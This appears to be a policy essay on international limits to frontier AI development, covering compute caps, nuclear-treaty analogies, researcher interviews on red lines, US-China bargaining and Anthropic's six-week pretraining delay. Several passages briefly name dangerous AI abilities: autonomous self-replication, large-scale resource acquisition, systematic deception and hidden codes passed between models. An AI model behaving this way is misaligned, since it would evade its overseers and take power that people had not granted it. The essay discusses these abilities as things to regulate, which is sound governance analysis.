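A fixed cap on computing power gets weaker every year. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability by about two thirds annually. After t years, a developer could therefore get the same result as a 10^24 run today from only

10^24 / 3^t

operations. After a little over four years this falls to 10^22, which sixteen H100s could manage in a week. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have saved about two years' worth of computing power on its own.

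The MIRI draft restricts research that would make AI training more efficient, and training runs that need approval could use only methods on an approved list. The coalition would check on researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, which Scher and colleagues think is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They concede that banning research is normally a bad idea. They list other drawbacks of the agreement, including lost benefits from AI, leaked secrets, the end of the American lead and new powers that a government could abuse.

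These are serious drawbacks, and they follow from choosing to limit computing power. A cap on the size of data centres would probably last only a few years unless it also banned scientists from studying certain subjects.

The draft may also come too late. Scher and colleagues warned that a halt should come before developers have AI that can do much of AI research, because after that point inspectors would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July, says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

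### What the nuclear figures limit

Hernández argues in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* that nuclear treaties succeeded because they banned specific precursors with clear thresholds rather than "whatever weapons might end humanity". She wants similar thresholds for AI. The nuclear figures she cites are real, but most were not set by treaty bans.

| Figure | Source | What it does |
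|---|---|---|
| Zero-yield tests | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | Bans every nuclear explosion, but the treaty is not in force |
| 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Guides inspectors on how much missing material they need to detect |
| Missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km | Missile Technology Control Regime, 1987 | Guides members on which exports to refuse |

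The IAEA calls 8 kilograms of plutonium a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. Inspectors plan their visits so they would notice in time if that much went missing. No treaty stops a country from owning more. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, owns over 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, more than 5,000 times that amount, most of it stored in Britain and France. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires Japan to accept inspections and forbids it from making a bomb with the plutonium.

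The missile figures come from an informal arrangement among exporting countries to refuse most sales of missiles above that size. Members may build such missiles for themselves, and several do. The test ban is the only treaty prohibition among Hernández's examples. It cannot enter into force until several more countries ratify it, including the United States and China.

Other agreements constrained governments more because they required them to give up things they wanted. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. The naval powers that signed the 1922 Washington treaty agreed to limit the size of their warships and scrapped dozens. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran could not enrich uranium beyond 3.67 percent or keep more than 300 kilograms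 of it. None of these agreements lasted. Japan left the naval treaty system in the 1930s, the United States abandoned the Iran deal in 2018, and the missile treaty collapsed the following year.

Hernández is therefore right that negotiators can set measurable limits on what comes before a catastrophe, and have done so, without defining the catastrophe itself. Her own examples support a more modest use of numbers, which is to help inspectors decide where to look. The MIRI draft uses numbers in both ways. Inspectors would use its threshold of 10^22 to decide which projects to watch, much as they use a significant quantity of plutonium, while its threshold of 10^24 is a ban like the one on intermediate-range missiles. A treaty could start with only the lower threshold, which would be easier to accept.

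Unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, the computing power needed for a dangerous model is unknown and keeps falling. Physics largely determines the plutonium figure, so the IAEA has been able to use the same one for decades.

Hernández herself calls compute caps blunt proxies that policymakers will adopt if nobody offers them anything better, and she expects companies' lawyers to find ways around them. She compares this to multinationals that legally avoid perhaps 80 percent of what a tax law was meant to collect. She suggests that a better line would be based on abilities, such as replicating autonomously, acquiring resources on a large scale or deceiving systematically. These are more directly related to the danger than the amount of compute is, but a developer may discover them only after training the model. A ban on capabilities would then require the developer to delete or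 lock away a model it had already paid for, and to keep it secure in the meantime.

### Researchers' doubts about red lines

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) encountered the same problem when they interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven were current or former employees of frontier AI companies and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were divided over whether red lines were a good response. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response if crossed, so some researchers were sceptical even of a measure milder than an absolute ban.

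The main objection, in one forecasting researcher's words, is that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk it is supposed to represent. A score on a coding test is easy to check, but a model could exceed it harmlessly, or become dangerous without reaching it. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger much better, but is hard to measure. The objection applies to the MIRI cap, because inspectors can count operations quite precisely but the danger a given count represents changes every year.

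Timing worried the researchers too. One thought a red line drawn too early would hold back useful work and one drawn too late would be useless. Another, at a frontier company, expected any fixed threshold to look "pretty silly" in hindsight. A third, who had left such a company, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". This is a fair defence, because although a crude rule will sometimes stop the wrong project, a company will find it harder to argue its way past a numerical limit than to persuade an official.

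Almost all the researchers favoured some form of transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds. Mandatory reports would let governments see how far AI research had been automated, but would not oblige anyone to stop. Seventeen of the researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the models best at coding and research for internal use. If they are right, a limit that applied only to released models would not cover the most important ones.

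The interviews are not a representative survey of the field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited 10 of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. One researcher identified the themes alone, and an AI model sorted the participants' positions for some of the results. The interviews took place almost a year before the break-ins of July 2026, which may have changed some minds. But the strength of the objection about concrete lines does not depend on how many researchers made it.

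### Stricter limits are harder to accept

The more directly a limit restricts the decisions that make models better, the more it constrains their developers. Rival governments are also less willing to accept such a limit, because they are competing over those decisions.

A government considering a joint limit might accept it if

r > v + qL

where r is the reduction in expected harm to its own country, v is the value of the AI progress it gives up, q is the chance that its rival secretly carries on, and L is what it would lose if the rival did. Suppose that a ban on hidden codes between models has an r of 1, a v of 0.5 and an L of 1. The government will accept it if it thinks the chance of cheating is below 50 percent. Suppose that a strict compute cap has an r of 12, a v of 5 and an L of 20. The cap is worth far more if both sides keep it, but the government will accept it only if the chance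 of cheating is below 35 percent.

These numbers are invented, but they fit Downs and colleagues' point that more demanding treaties need more enforcement. Inspections may still not be enough, because a government that thought the danger was a tenth as large would put r at 1.2 for the compute cap and would refuse the cap even if cheating were impossible.

Plenty of evidence supports the view that neither power will slow down. In September 2026, Bessent and China's foreign ministry both rejected calls to do so. Hernández, who favours a ban on AGI, doubts that states would agree to halt all frontier development, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement they propose does not exist. The experts at the Athens Roundtable expected governments and companies to claim national security exemptions and to argue that superficial human oversight was enough because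 winning the race mattered more.

Scher and colleagues reply that leaders would change their minds if they understood the risk, since even a 10 percent chance of extinction is far above what governments accept in other fields such as nuclear power. They propose proceeding in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues for a bolder first step in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. The pause would give up part of the American lead before China had promised anything, but it would test Bessent's assumption that China won't cooperate.

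The United States could also offer to relax its export controls on advanced chips, which China wants, in exchange for a joint slowdown. The MIRI draft contains a version of this bargain, in which states that join could have access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while states that stay out would be denied chips. This would give China more reason to join. But the same chips would help China catch up quickly if the agreement collapsed, so the bargain makes sense for the United States only if the chips go to declared facilities and inspectors can monitor their use.

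In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to improve their models more slowly. His plan, summarized in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is for the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to hold China back.

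This would let the United States keep its chips, but it offers China little in return for restraint. A Chinese government that believed the controls were meant to keep it permanently behind would have good reason to suspect that a joint slowdown had the same purpose. Lifland also doubts that the lead is long enough, and thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, much longer than the lead would allow without Chinese cooperation.

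The two countries may also value the same limit differently. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there tend to think an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, is impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies mostly want to make money from applications. If so, China might lose relatively little by accepting a cap on the largest models, as long as it could keep using existing ones, but it would also see less reason for the cap.

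### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training the model, and no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

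The AI Futures Project's model suggests a much smaller effect on the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland reports a median delay of two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay is probably short mainly because Anthropic postponed a training run without stopping its research, so its staff could keep improving the methods they would use in January.

Anthropic has also adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on improving AI. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. He proposes the wait as a way to limit self-improvement without defining exactly when it becomes dangerous, since AI companies have used AI in minor parts of their research for years. An outsider could check when the wait began more easily than a model's capacity to improve itself, though a regulator would still have to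 decide which models were new and powerful enough to count.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such waiting periods would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). The table compares its results with Lifland's.

| Limit | Lifland's estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one training run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities | None given |
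| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated | 37 days until superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for each new model | About 2 months until AI research is fully automated, for a wait of 60–90 days | 126 days until superintelligence |

The two sets of figures measure delays to different events and come from the same family of models, so they don't independently confirm each other. They suggest that repeated waits delay development much more than postponing one training run. But 126 days is still far less than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped slower development might provide. Gould and Bostock explain that during the wait, researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

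Anthropic postponed the run to better protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment. Six weeks of that work might be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later as a result. The delay also shows that a leading developer will sometimes accept a real commercial cost for safety when no law requires it.

But Anthropic set the standard itself and can change it, and its competitors don't have to wait. If they use the six weeks to catch up, Anthropic will find the next delay harder to justify to its investors. *Pacing the Frontier* describes this pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone. The employees who signed it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing all frontier AI development together.
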